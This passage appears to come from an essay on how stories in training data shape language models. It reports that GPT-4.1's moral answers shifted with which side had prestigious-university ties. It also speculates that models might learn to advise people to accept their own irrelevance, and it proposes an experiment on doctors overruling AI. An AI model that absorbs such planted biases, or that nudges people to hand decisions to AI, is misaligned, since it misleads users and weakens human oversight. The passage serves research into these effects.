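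Models also picked up moral opinions from the stories. In some, characters argued about whether to put future generations or people alive today first. When the characters who favoured future generations had links to elite universities such as Yale, and their opponents to less famous ones, GPT-4.1 later favoured future generations in 55% of its answers. With the universities swapped, it did so in 21%. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what is right by asking a model, because its answer may depend on which side had links to prestigious universities in the stories it learned from.

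Several bystander stories have a speaker who sounds rather like an AI assistant. Chiang's editor is courteous, well informed and resigned to being overtaken. A model trained on thousands of such editors might politely advise people to accept their own irrelevance. This is a guess. The experiments in *Story Imprinting* used thousands of very similar stories late in training, whereas Chiang's page is one among billions.

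Researchers could test the guess by training one model on many stories in which people contentedly hand over their decisions and another on stories in which people keep making their own. They could then ask both models whether a hospital should let its doctors overrule its AI.
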